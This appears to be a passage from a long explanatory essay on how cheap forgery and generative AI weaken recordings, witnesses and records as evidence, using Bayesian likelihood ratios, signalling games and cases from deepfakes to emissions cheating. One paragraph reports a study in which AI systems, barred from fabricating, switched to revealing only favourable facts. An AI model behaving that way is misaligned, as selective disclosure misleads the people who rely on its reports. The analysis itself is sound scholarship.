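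Records that damage the people who supply them are also stronger evidence than they look. Rini imagines Nixon claiming that someone had synthesised his voice on the Watergate tape. Even with today's software, this would have been a poor excuse, because the tape came from a recording system that Nixon had installed himself, and he had fought to avoid handing it over. If he had never given the order on the tape, it is hard to see why anyone with control of the tapes would have invented it. The recording of Junichi Fukuda was different, because his accuser supplied it. To decide whether to trust a damaging recording, a judge needs to know both whom it damages and who produced it. This rule will become less reliable over time, since forgers who know that judges trust dull or self-damaging records will try to make them.

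When anyone can fake a record, the records that people produce in answer to a challenge lose the most value. In 2016 a reporter accused Corey Lewandowski, Trump's campaign manager, of grabbing her arm. The campaign replied that none of the more than 100 reporters and cameras had captured it. Journalists then found two videos, from different angles, that showed him doing it. Rini explains that the videos were convincing because nobody thought a person could fake one overnight to fit a new accusation.

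Now suppose that anyone can fake a video. The judge has already heard the accusation, and a false accuser presumably wants to be believed, so motive is close to 1. A video from the accuser then adds little to her word, because a false accuser could have supplied one just as easily. A video from someone with no side in the quarrel would still add something.

### *Phantom Evidence*

All of these false records come from somebody who wants to deceive. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, July 2026) describes how convincing false results can appear in science even when nobody wants to. Developers train generative AI to produce output that people find plausible, but training does not directly reward truth, so the system can produce something convincing even when nothing supports it. In terms of the three probabilities, it is as if the probability of motive were always 1. The system fills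 a boring gap as fluently as an interesting one, so being dull does not protect a claim from being made up.

The paper's main idea is the difference between a perceived and an actual likelihood ratio. Someone who sees a detailed and apparently correct output thinks of all the other outputs that were possible, and supposes that a system with no real information would have hit on this one by a fluke. If there seem to be $N$ possibilities, the observer takes the false-report rate to be $1/N$. But the system never ranges over all $N$. It concentrates on a much smaller set of convincing outputs. If it produces a convincing output one time in $k$ when the claimed result is absent, the real false-report rate is $1/k$, and

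$$\frac{\text{perceived likelihood ratio}}{\text{actual likelihood ratio}} = \frac{N}{k}.$$

Kamitani and Shirakawa call this excess, measured on a logarithmic scale, "phantom evidence". In their running example, the observer imagines a million possibilities and so assumes that the system would give a convincing output with nothing behind it one time in a million, when it actually does so one time in 50. Genuine results look convincing nine times in ten, so the observer perceives a likelihood ratio of 900,000 when the actual ratio is 45.

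The evidence is even weaker if the researcher tries several analyses and reports the best. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one looks convincing by luck is about 33%, and the actual likelihood ratio falls to 2.7. In bits, where each bit doubles the odds, the observer thinks they have 19.8 bits of evidence but has only 1.4. If the claim has a prior of 1 in 1,000, the observer will arrive at a posterior of 99.9% when it should be about 0.3%.

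Their example comes from their own field, which uses brain scans to reconstruct what a person is looking at. Image generators make these reconstructions look like photographs, even when the scan has contributed little more than the general category of the object. Suppose a genuine reconstruction looks realistic 95% of the time, and an empty one, which carries no real information from the brain, looks realistic 90% of the time. Realism then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. Now suppose a judge uses the reconstruction to pick out the image the person saw from 100 candidates. The judge might succeed 90% of the time with a genuine reconstruction and 1% of the time with an empty one, which gives a ratio of 90. The same picture provides much stronger evidence under the second test because an empty reconstruction can pass it only by luck.

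Such tests can also mislead. Shirakawa and colleagues reanalyzed one published study and found that reconstructions matched the correct image in a pair about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the test compared images using the same features the software had used to build the reconstructions. On an independent measure, accuracy was close to chance.

The paper also explains why polishing a record adds no evidence. Software can turn a blurred face from a security camera into a sharp portrait, but the added detail comes from other faces in its training data. If two different men would have left exactly the same blur, the software would receive the same input in both cases and could produce the right portrait for each only by luck. This follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality, which implies that no step that works only from the original recording can add information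 about the event. Sharpening can still help a viewer notice what was already there, but it often increases phantom evidence by making the picture more persuasive without making it better evidence.

The theorem does not apply if an editor knows whom the police suspect and steers the software towards the suspect's face. The portrait may then look like the suspect, but the likeness comes from the editor and is no evidence that the camera recorded him.

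Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that their mathematics is ordinary Bayesian inference. A competent researcher would also measure how often a procedure succeeds by chance instead of assuming one in $N$, so the size of the phantom depends on how naive the audience is. Their figure for the gap is therefore best read as a warning about impressive detail, not as a correction to apply to a particular record. A judge needs the actual false-report rate, which Kamitani and Shirakawa propose to measure by running the whole procedure where the claimed result is absent.

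### Do videos now carry less information?

Philosophers disagree about how much people lose when recordings become easy to fake. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Fallis argues that videos will carry less information because of deepfakes, which are realistic videos that machine learning has altered or generated. He uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of signals. On this kind of account, a signal carries information about an event to the extent that it changes the event's probability. Deepfakes weaken that effect by lowering the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a video is to appear if the event happened than if it didn't.

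Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes shallow epistemic graves*, reply that false positives may become more common and the threat still be negligible. The two positions are easier to reconcile once the prior is in view:

| Prior | Posterior at a likelihood ratio of 9,000 | At 90 | At 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.99% | 99% | 64% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 91% | 17% |
| 1% | 99% | 48% | 1.8% |
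| 0.1% | 90% | 8% | 0.2% |

A fall from 9,000 to 90 is a hundredfold loss of evidential strength, but it barely matters for a claim that was already as likely as not. If a colleague sends a video of her daughter's school play, a ratio of 90 is more than enough. The same fall severely weakens the case for a surprising claim, which is the kind people most need a video to settle. For surprising claims that are also valuable to a forger, Fallis is right, and the loss can be nearly total.

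Sorell (2022) objects in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* that deepfakes need not taint videos as a whole. The three probabilities support his point, because "video" is too broad a category to have a single false-report rate, just as "testimony" was for Hume. A clip from a broadcaster that would lose its licence for faking it is less likely to be forged than an anonymous clip on a messaging app, even if the two look identical.

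### Recordings as a check on what people say

Rini worries less about people believing fakes than about people no longer trusting recordings and so taking less care over what they say. After Trump dismissed James Comey as head of the FBI in 2017, Comey gave an account of their conversations. Trump hinted that he had tapes, but none appeared. Many observers then believed Comey more, and Rini argues that he had good reason to be truthful because he must have known that a president might secretly record visitors.

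If a liar can dismiss any recording as a fake, the risk of being recorded deters lying less. Testimony then becomes less reliable even when nobody produces a recording. Suppose that when an event didn't happen, witnesses falsely report it one time in 100 if they think a recording might expose them, and one time in 20 if they don't. If they report real events nine times in ten, the likelihood ratio of their testimony falls from 90 to 18. A listener who initially thought the event 10% likely would then consider it 67% likely after hearing the testimony, instead of 91%. Fallis's argument concerns only the video itself, so it doesn't account for this loss.

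The size of the loss would depend on how sure a liar can be of escaping. A recording with a likelihood ratio of 90 is imperfect, but it would still expose most people whose honesty was already in some doubt. An office worker who lies about a car accident cannot easily claim that a stranger's dashboard camera was part of a plot against him, but a head of government can make that kind of claim because other people really do have a strong motive to forge recordings of him. Rini's fear is therefore most plausible for politicians, and she limits her claim to public events.

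She also thinks that recordings will go from being something like seeing an event to something like being told about it. Her example is a nineteenth-century painting of a Greek temple in Sicily that did not match her memory of the place. A photograph showed that the painter had moved things around to improve the composition. She trusted the photograph without asking who had taken it, whereas a painting is only as reliable as the painter. She expects recordings to become only as reliable as the people who make them.

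Viewers used to be able to ignore who supplied a recording. If one would-be forger in 1,000 went ahead and one forgery in ten passed, even a recording from a sworn enemy, with a motive of 1, had a likelihood ratio of 9,000. Now that would-be forgers often go ahead and their forgeries often pass, a recording's worth depends mostly on who supplied it and what they wanted. Viewers therefore have to judge the source, although the change is gradual and there is no point in the arithmetic at which a recording becomes a different kind of evidence.

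### Is the alarm overdone?

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that viewers have always had to rely on the people behind a recording, because trust in photographs rests on a social practice. Newspapers and forensic laboratories punish people who manipulate pictures, and viewers rely on that even if they have never thought about it. He compares a camera to a thermometer, which is only as reliable as the people who design and maintain it. Faked videos break the rules of this practice, but people were already breaking them with misleading edits and false captions, so he sees deepfakes as "a quantitative downgrade".

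His history shows that the problem is old. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of ghosts, a New York newspaper asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later Eugène Appert published scenes of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that had just fallen. He hired actors to pose, pasted photographs of real Communards' heads onto their bodies, and set the figures against photographs of the actual streets. In the 1920s the *New York Evening Graphic* illustrated scandals with composite pictures of scenes that no one had photographed.

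Newspaper photographs became more trustworthy without becoming harder to fake. By the late 1890s, journalists had turned "fake" from a neutral word for a technique into an insult. News photographers adopted the insult too, and built a professional identity around not faking. Of the three probabilities, the chance that someone had a motive to forge stayed the same and the chance that a forgery would pass was often high, but shame and the fear of dismissal kept the chance of forging low. Habgood-Coote uses this to explain why digital editing did not destroy trust in photographs either.

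Rini answers the Photoshop comparison by arguing that photographs have stayed credible because people could check them against video. In 2019 a photograph seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger at a rally. A journalist who suspected it was doctored looked for footage, which showed something only slightly less strange. If video becomes as doubtful as photographs, we may have nothing similar to check either against. Habgood-Coote suggests that we might instead check sources against one another, without treating any of them as the foundation.

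Part of his case is out of date. He described most deepfakes as crude, and he stressed the skill, computing power and large collections of images needed to make a good one. That fits the 2022 fake video of Volodymyr Zelensky, in which the head was badly attached, but not what a beginner can make now. His argument about norms does not depend on deepfakes being crude or hard to make. If anything, it matters more now that technical difficulty no longer holds forgers back.

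The history is less comforting than he makes it sound, though. Faked and heavily retouched pictures were common in the press for decades before professional standards took hold, and in the 1930s a historian still took Appert's montages for photographs of staged events. Those standards also applied to identifiable people. A news photographer who fakes a picture can lose his job, but someone who posts a clip anonymously doesn't face that risk. Norms can therefore keep the forging probability low for a known source, but they barely lower it for an unknown one. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, likewise looks to institutions rather than digital tools for a better safeguard. Under that approach, an anonymous clip is worth little more than its motive ceiling allows, even if it is genuine.

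## What happens when forgers and judges anticipate each other?

The false-report rate for a kind of record can change, because forgers react to how judges behave. Someone thinking of faking a receipt considers how likely the insurer is to pay out on it, and the insurer considers how many customers are faking receipts. Many more people would fake receipts if insurers trusted every receipt, and nobody would bother if insurers trusted none. Economists have studied this mutual anticipation since the 1970s, and their work suggests that cheap forgery often hurts other people more than the people it fools.

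### Costly signals

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can learn anything from a qualification that any applicant could get. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2, and the employer can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, in money and effort, and the more productive workers only 0.5. Education doesn't make anyone better at the job. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers don't study, because they would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, but the more productive workers do, because they spend only 0.75 for the same gain. The employer's belief that educated workers are more productive is therefore correct.

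This works only because education costs the less productive workers more. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. A genuine record is an extreme case of such a signal. A person who really had the accident usually gets the receipt for nothing, while a false claimant has to pay to forge one, and cheap forgery removes that difference.

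Something similar has already happened to job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short tasks. Before language models, tailoring a proposal to the job took effort, and effort predicted who would finish the work. A proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids of between $30 and $250. Once language models were in wide use, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted who would complete the job. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without this signal, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

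In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied how employers on the same site behaved after it launched a one-click cover-letter writer in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and getting a callback fell by 52%. A machine-written cover letter isn't a forgery, but applicants who wrote their own also got less credit for tailoring, because employers couldn't tell which letters those were. Callbacks became more closely tied to reputation scores, which may favour established workers over newcomers. The study found no change in overall hiring or wages, so the harm seems to have been in who got the work.

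### Cheap talk, and evidence that people can hide but not fake

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that cost nothing to send and that nobody can check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such messages can still be informative if the two sides' interests partly agree. The sender reports only a range that contains the truth, and the messages are more informative when those interests are closer. If a builder wants his client to expect a slightly longer job than it will really be, the client might believe him when he says "weeks, not days", but not when he says "17 days". A claimant who wants the judge to accept the claim whether or not it is true shares no such interest with the judge. Showing the judge a record is also cheap talk if forging one costs nothing.

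Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered the opposite extreme, a salesman who may conceal facts about his product but cannot misstate them. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 10. A salesman whose product scores 10 will prove it. Buyers then know that a silent salesman's product scores at most 9, so a salesman whose product scores 9 does better by proving that, and the same reasoning continues down the scale. Buyers end up assuming the worst about any product whose salesman is silent, and salesmen disclose everything.

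The argument holds only if buyers can tell that the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom also showed that if buyers can take in only a few facts, the salesman may pick the most flattering ones. *Verification Required* (2026) tested AI systems as senders and receivers of information, and they behaved in much the same way. A disclosure rule largely stopped the senders from fabricating, but they switched to revealing only favourable facts.

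If a salesman with a 1 can forge a 10, Milgrom's argument fails at the first step. In most real cases, lying is possible but something discourages it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models the whole range, from lying with no deterrent to being unable to lie. People may be deterred by the risk of a penalty after an audit, by their dislike of lying, or by the work of falsifying, as when a manager spends time "cooking the numbers". In the model, almost everyone exaggerates and the listener allows for it. The listener would underestimate anyone who told the plain truth, so honest people have to exaggerate too. As the deterrents weaken, more senders make the highest claim available, and the listener can no longer tell them apart.

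### A forging game

A simple game shows who loses when forgery gets cheaper. Of 1,000 people who make a claim, 200 make a true one and can show a genuine record for free. The other 800 have no record but can forge one at a cost $c$, and they gain $b$ if the judge accepts it. The judge can't tell a forgery from a genuine record, and accepts a record only if it is at least 50% likely to be genuine. Everyone knows these numbers.

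If $c$ is greater than $b$, forging costs more than it could bring in, so nobody forges. Every record is genuine and the judge accepts all 200.

If $c$ is less than $b$, neither side can settle on a simple policy. If the judge accepted every record, all 800 false claimants would forge, so only 20% of the records would be genuine and the judge should reject them all. But if the judge rejected every record, nobody would forge, so all the records would be genuine and the judge should accept them. The only stable outcome, which economists call an equilibrium, lies in between and has to meet two conditions.

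The judge must have no reason to move towards accepting or rejecting everything, so exactly half the records must be genuine. Since 200 are genuine, another 200 must be forgeries, which means that a quarter of the 800 false claimants forge.

The false claimants must also have no reason to move towards all forging or all holding back, so forging must just break even. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of records, then

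$$a \times b = c, \quad \text{so} \quad a = \frac{c}{b}.$$

Judges could accept the same share of records without deciding each one at random. Some judges could be lenient and others strict, or they could ask for extra paperwork that only some claimants happen to have.

Now let $b$ be 100 and let the cost of forging fall.

| Per 1,000 claimants | Forging costs over 100 | Forging costs 20 | Forging costs 1 |
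|---|---|---|---|
| Forgeries that people make | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Genuine records that the judge accepts | 200 | 40 | 2 |
| Forgeries that the judge accepts | 0 | 40 | 2 |

When the cost of forging falls from 20 to 1, the share of genuine claimants the judge accepts falls from 20% to 1%. Forgers don't benefit, because they break even in both cases. The judge is no worse off either, because he accepts equal numbers of genuine and forged records each time. The judge's loss came earlier, when the cost of forging first dropped below 100 and the record stopped being proof. After that, honest claimants bear the whole loss from cheaper forgery. Their expected gain from a true record is $a \times b$, which equals $c$, the cost of forging one.

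An institution that counted only the forgeries it accepted would see the number fall from 40 to 2 and might think the problem was going away.

Raising the standard of proof doesn't change the acceptance rate. If the judge required 90% instead of 50%, only about 22 people would forge, but the judge would still accept a share $c/b$ of records, because any higher share would make forging worthwhile again. Under the motive ceiling, everyone with a motive to forge does so. In this game, at the 50% standard, three-quarters of them hold back, but only because the judge turns away so many honest people.

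### When most claimants are genuine

Suppose instead that 800 of the 1,000 claimants are genuine and 200 are not. If forging costs less than 100, all 200 false claimants forge. The records are still 80% genuine, so the judge accepts every one.

Honest claimants lose nothing in this case, however cheap forgery becomes. Forgers gain 80 each when forging costs 20 and 99 each when it costs 1. The judge loses, as does whoever pays for the 200 false claims. Everyone now has a record, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and seeing a record leaves the probability that a claimant is genuine at its starting value of 80%.

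The two cases differ in whether the judge would accept a claimant without seeing any record. If 80% of claimants are genuine, a judge who requires at least a 50% chance that a claimant is genuine would accept them without one. A judge who requires 90% would not, so the first case applies and honest claimants are accepted at the rate $c/b$. Easy forgery therefore does the most harm to people making true claims that judges were already inclined to doubt.

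### Can the judge do better by fixing a rule in advance?

In the game, the judge decides after the records arrive. An institution might instead announce its policy beforehand. If forging costs 20 and 200 of the 1,000 claimants are genuine, it could promise to accept 19% of records, chosen at random. Forging would then cost 20 for an expected gain of 19, so nobody would forge, and the institution would accept 38 genuine claimants and no false ones. But honest claimants would be no better off than before, and the institution would be tempted to break its promise because it would be rejecting 162 people it knew were honest.

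Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, worked out the best test for a judge who can commit to one. One of their examples is car emissions testing, where some manufacturers installed software that reduced emissions only during the test. If the legal limit is 100 units, and faking an improvement of 20 units costs as much as approval is worth, the regulator should set the pass mark at 80. A car that emits 95 is legal, and its maker will pay to fake the missing 15 units. A car that emits 105 would need to fake 25, which isn't worth it. All the legal cars pass and all the illegal ones fail, though the makers of some legal cars have to cheat to get the approval they deserve. According to Perez-Richet and Skreta, Lacker and Weinberg (1989) had similarly shown that a risk-sharing contract which leads to some falsification can do better than the best one that rules it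 out.

When falsifying is cheaper, even the strictest pass mark isn't enough, and the best test must approve some illegal cars so that their makers don't bother to cheat. When falsifying is cheaper still, and the regulator would reject an untested car, the best test also fails some legal cars. When falsifying costs nothing, no test is informative, and the regulator approves either every car or none, depending on what it believed about the cars before testing.

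### Detection and penalties

The cost that matters to a forger includes the risk of getting caught. Suppose that a check exposes a forgery with probability $d$, that it never flags a genuine record by mistake, and that an exposed forger pays a penalty $F$. Forging breaks even when

$$a \times (1-d) \times b = c + dF, \quad \text{so} \quad a = \frac{c + dF}{(1-d)\,b}.$$

If the formula gives more than 1, nobody forges and the judge accepts every record. The table again uses 200 genuine claimants out of 1,000 and the lowest forging cost, 1.

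| Chance of detection | Penalty | Forgeries that people make | Share of genuine records that the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 200 | 1% |
| 20% | None | 250 | 1.25% |
| 20% | 100 | 250 | 26% |
| 20% | 400 | 0 | 100% |
| 80% | None | 800 | 100% |

A weak detector with no penalty achieves almost nothing, because a forger who gets caught loses only 1. Forgers even make more attempts, since the judge can now trust the records that pass a little more. If the same detector comes with a penalty of four times the prize, forging stops even though the software is as cheap as ever, because the penalty deters forgers as difficulty used to.

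In the last row, nearly everything depends on the detector. All 800 false claimants submit forgeries, but only 160 get past it, so 56% of the remaining records are genuine and the judge accepts them all, including the 160 forgeries. For honest claimants to be accepted, the detector only needs to catch just over three-quarters of forgeries. Perez-Richet and Skreta likewise found that detection helps most when falsifying is cheap, and that nothing else helps when it is free.

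*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also treats the share of fakes as something people choose, and expects labelling rules with penalties to reduce it. *Truth and Deception* (2026) finds that, in theory, a combination of costs for lying and for deceiving can make communication fully revealing while keeping the sender's losses bounded. For an anonymous clip, though, the penalty $F$ is close to zero. Digital signatures instead raise $c$ by making forgery harder, and spot checks of an AI system's logs raise $d$.

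### What the game leaves out

The worst result, in which honest claimants are almost always turned away, happens only if enough people are willing to forge. If 90% of the false claimants refused to forge on principle, at most 80 would forge, so at least 71% of records would be genuine and the judge would accept them all. In the example, honest claimants start to suffer only once more than a quarter of false claimants are willing to forge.

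Other omissions make the game too optimistic. For example, it assumes genuine claimants get their records for free. If it cost them 5 to find and submit a record, they would stop submitting records once forging cost 1, because their expected gain would also be only 1. The judge would then have no genuine records to accept.

The game also assumes that every judge is careful. Suppose instead that 2% of judges believe whatever they see. When forging costs 1, a forger can expect to gain 2 from the credulous judges alone, so all 800 false claimants forge, and the careful judges respond by rejecting everything. The credulous judges still accept 20 records, of which 16 are forged. When forging cost 20, the credulous judges would have made no difference, because an expected gain of 2 would not have covered the cost.

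Judges also need time to notice that the cost of forgery has changed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that the cost of a convincing clip fell within two years, from 2022 to 2024. A judge who kept accepting 20% of records after the cost fell from 20 to 1 would make forgery very profitable until they changed that rate. Cui and colleagues found that employers on Freelancer.com gave less weight to tailored letters within a month of the tool's launch, and that experienced employers reduced the weight more. Those employers hired regularly and could see how the work turned out, whereas many judges of records never see the results of their decisions.

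Finally, each claimant appears only once. Spence thought that signalling costs matter most for people like job seekers, who are in the market too rarely to build a reputation for reliability. For a newspaper or an accountant, losing a reputation is a large penalty even if the law sets none. That threat is a weaker deterrent for someone who plans to leave the business soon, or who would gain more from one successful forgery than from being trusted afterwards.

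Repeated dealings also let a judge test the same person many times, but faking limits how much this helps. In *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026), an employer can keep testing a worker on probation, and a bad worker can pay to manipulate each result. The more a single test could reveal, the more a bad worker gains by faking it, so the employer has to limit how much she tries to learn at once. She either decides correctly after a costly delay or decides at once and risks a mistake.

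## Do more witnesses, copies or logs help?

A judge who doubts one record can ask for another. Enough agreeing witnesses can establish almost anything if they are *independent*, meaning that their errors are unrelated. Two people at the same window will usually agree about whether there was a crash, because they can both see the street. They are still independent if, whether or not there was a crash, a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely.

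### The multiplication rule

When witnesses are independent, the chance that they all report a real event is the product of their true-report rates. The chance that they all report an event that did not happen is the product of their false-report rates. Dividing the first product by the second gives the same result as multiplying the witnesses' own likelihood ratios together:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times LR_1 \times LR_2 \times \dots \times LR_n$$

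Suppose a claim has a prior probability of one in a million and each witness's report has a likelihood ratio of 9. Six witnesses multiply the odds by 531,441, which raises the claim's probability to 35%. A seventh raises it to 83% and an eighth to 98%.

Witness reports are easy to combine wrongly. An anonymous essay of 1699, which Earman discusses, argued that if each report gives an event a probability of 10%, then twenty reports fail only if all twenty are wrong. The chance of that is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the event would be 88% probable. Earman points out that one could just as well multiply the chances that each report is right, and conclude that extra witnesses make the event less likely. Both methods are wrong because the 10% already includes the prior, which is the event's probability before any reports. If the prior was also 10%, each report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and twenty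 of them leave the probability at 10%.

### Babbage's answer to Hume

Babbage took Hume to mean that no number of witnesses could prove a miracle, because people sometimes speak falsely and nature never departs from its laws. In a chapter of 1838 that Earman reprints, he replied by estimating both improbabilities. From experience alone, he set the odds against a dead man coming back to life at 200 billion to one. If a witness is wrong one time in 100, six unconnected witnesses will agree in error one time in a trillion, which is five times as improbable as the miracle. The odds rule supports his calculation, giving the six a combined likelihood ratio of about 941 billion and the miracle a probability of about 82%.

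In a technical note, Babbage supposed that a trillion people had died without returning to life. He found that 25 witnesses would be enough to establish a return if each told ten truths for every falsehood, and 13 if each told a hundred. His standard was generous to Hume, because it required the probability that the witnesses were all wrong to fall below the prior probability of the miracle. Making the miracle more probable than not would take only 13 of the less reliable witnesses or seven of the more reliable ones.

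Babbage assumed witnesses who tell the truth more often than not, but Earman shows that they need only be more likely to report an event when it happened than when it didn't. For example, excitable witnesses might report an event 90% of the time when it has happened and 60% of the time when it hasn't. Each report has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, but 35 independent reports would raise the probability of a one-in-a-million claim above 50%. Laplace missed this because his formula seems to have assumed that a witness who reports an event 90% of the time when it has happened must report it 10% of the time when it hasn't.

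Even independent witnesses may not provide enough evidence, however many there are. If each is weaker than the last, their combined likelihood ratio can stay below a fixed limit. For example, if the ratios are 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, with the excess over 1 halving each time, their product never exceeds 2.4.

The bigger limitation, which Babbage acknowledged, is that his calculation treats collusion as "by hypothesis, out of the question". He thought nobody had yet collected enough facts about collusion to calculate with.

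### One forger behind every report

The earlier claim had a prior of one in a million. Suppose that if it is false, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single forger made all the reports. That forger is a *common source*, a person or system that can produce several reports or records that seem separate.

To give the claim its best chance, suppose that every witness would report the event if it happened, and that an honest witness reports it falsely one time in nine. Each honest report still has a likelihood ratio of 9. Let $f$ be the chance of the forger. If the claim is false, $n$ reports can appear because the forger made them, or because there was no forger and $n$ honest witnesses all made the same mistake. The combined likelihood ratio is therefore

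$$\frac{1}{f + (1-f)/9^n} < \frac{1}{f}.$$

| Reports | Likelihood ratio if certainly independent | Posterior | Likelihood ratio with a 1 in 1,000 chance of one forger | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.0009% | 8.9 | 0.0009% |
| 3 | 729 | 0.07% | 422 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 59,049 | 5.6% | 983 | 0.1% |
| 7 | 4.8 million | 83% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 99.97% | 1,000 | 0.1% |

By the fifth report, forgery accounts for almost all the remaining chance of getting such reports if the claim is false. Honest error adds very little, so a thousand more reports would make almost no difference. Forgery is easy to overlook because allowing for it barely changes the value of a single report. But a judge who ignored it and multiplied the likelihood ratios of ten reports would be almost certain of a claim that deserved a probability of 0.1%.

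In Babbage's day, extra witnesses gave some protection even against plots, because a plotter had to recruit and rehearse each one and keep them all quiet. If each extra accomplice halved the plot's chance of success, the ceiling of 1,000 would double with each report after the first, and eleven reports would raise the claim's probability to just over 50%. Generative AI removes this protection. The hundredth fake record is about as easy to make as the first, and there are no accomplices who might confess. One person can make a video, three witness statements, a receipt and a week of messages that all support one another. Adding records therefore hardly lowers the chance that one forger made them all, and the ceiling stays at 1,000.

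Records from one generator can share errors even if nobody forged them. Kamitani and Shirakawa calculate how much information is lost when results are noisy measurements of the same quantity. If the correlation between results is only 0.1, then 100 of them carry about as much information as nine independent ones, and 1,000 carry about as much as ten. The exact figures depend on their statistical model, but they suggest how little many successful results from one system may add.

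### When agreement counts against a claim

The table is based on the assumption that witnesses never miss a real event. In practice they sometimes do, so perfect agreement among many witnesses is suspicious in itself.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues applied this to police line-ups in *Too good to be true* (2016). From experiments in which witnesses picked the culprit 52% of the time when he was present, they estimated that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. They then assumed that one line-up in 100 is so biased that each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. On their figures, if the suspect is 50% likely to be guilty before any witness is asked, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise that probability to 95%. It peaks at about 94% with three witnesses and falls to 59% with ten, because ten witnesses would all pick a guilty man only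 about once in 700 fair line-ups, but would all pick the suspect in about one in three biased ones.

The 1% is a guess, but the effect also appears at much lower rates. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule in the Talmud that a defendant must go free if all the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, found him guilty. They also note that if a fault weakens a test without making it useless, enough agreeing results will eventually push the probability back up. More records don't help in this way when a forger controls all of them and ignores the facts, because the records then contain no evidence of what happened.

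Agreement in detail is harder to interpret. Laplace imagined two witnesses, one right nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten, who both say that number 2 was drawn from an urn of 100 numbers. If both are wrong, they must have independently picked the same wrong number out of 99, so the probability that they are right is 2,079 in 2,080. If the urn held only two numbers, it would be 21 in 22. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) applies the same reasoning to court testimony. An eyewitness whose odd story would clear the defendant may seem to be making it up, but a second, independent eyewitness who tells the same story makes both more credible, because two liars would be unlikely to invent it separately.

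Laplace assumed there was no "secret agreement" between his witnesses. If the second had only repeated the first, the probability of number 2 would have stayed at 90%, as it was on the first witness's word alone. Detailed agreement makes separate mistakes very unlikely, but witnesses may agree either because the story is true or because it has a common source.

The way accounts agree can help show whether they come from honest witnesses or from a shared script. Honest witnesses notice different things and use their own words. If two of them would share a whole sentence one time in 1,000, and people working from one script would do so half the time, a shared sentence multiplies the odds of a script by 500. Shared mistakes are especially strong evidence of a script, because two accounts may name the same street simply because it is the right one, but that doesn't explain why both misspell it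 in the same way.

### Earman's five ways out

Many Americans tell pollsters that aliens have abducted them. Earman doesn't believe them, and he asks how someone who accepts the multiplication rule can hold out against so many witnesses. He finds only five ways:

1. Reject Bayesian reasoning, or its treatment of multiple witnesses.
2. Give alien abductions a prior of zero.
3. Give them a prior above zero, but too low for even a million witnesses to overcome.
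4. Deny that the witnesses are independent.
5. Deny that the witnesses are likelier to report an abduction if it happened than if it did not.

Earman thinks the reasoning is correct. He calls a prior of zero rash, because no evidence could change it and life capable of space travel may well have evolved on planets around other stars. He is also suspicious of attributing his disbelief to a very low prior, because he says he would still not believe if a poll found hundreds of millions of people reporting abductions. The arithmetic supports his suspicion, since 105 independent witnesses, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, would raise even a prior of one in $10^{100}$ above one half. Anyone who would still disbelieve a million witnesses is almost certainly doubting the witnesses, even if they blame a low prior.

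Earman finds it most plausible to doubt that the witnesses are independent. People who report alien abductions draw similar pictures of their captors and describe similar examinations of their bodies, and he attributes these similarities to press stories and television. It is also legitimate to doubt that the witnesses are even minimally reliable. Hume seems to have done this when he said he would not believe that Elizabeth I had risen from the dead even if her doctors, her court and Parliament all proclaimed it. Earman thinks this doubt applies to faith-healing meetings, where collective hysteria stops people from reporting accurately, and he suspects that abduction stories are similar.

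Both are claims about people, so evidence can count for or against them. Earman admits that his view of hysteria is a personal opinion, and that supporting it would take research into how hysteria works and into particular cases. He also accepts that someone could in principle find independent and reliable witnesses to an alien abduction, and says pieces of a flying saucer would sway him. A judge who calls the witnesses unreliable only because their story is absurd hasn't done that research.

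### Is a new source better than the old one?

If a judge can get one more report, it seems obvious that it should come from a new source. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, showed that this is not always so. In their model a source is either perfectly reliable or ignores the facts and says yes at some fixed rate. Here are the likelihood ratios for a source with a 20% chance of being reliable, when it reports directly on the claim:

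| How often an unreliable source says yes | One report | Two reports from the same source | Reports from two sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 2.25 | 7.25 | 5.1 |
| 90% of the time | 1.28 | 1.31 | 1.63 |
| Always | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.56 |

In the top row, an unreliable source would seldom say yes twice, so a second yes is good evidence that the source is reliable, which also makes its first yes more credible. A yes from a separate source doesn't support the first source's reliability in the same way. In general, if $r$ is the chance that a source is reliable and $a$ is how often an unreliable one says yes, two sources that each say yes are better evidence than one source that says yes twice when $(1-r)(1-a)$ is below one half.

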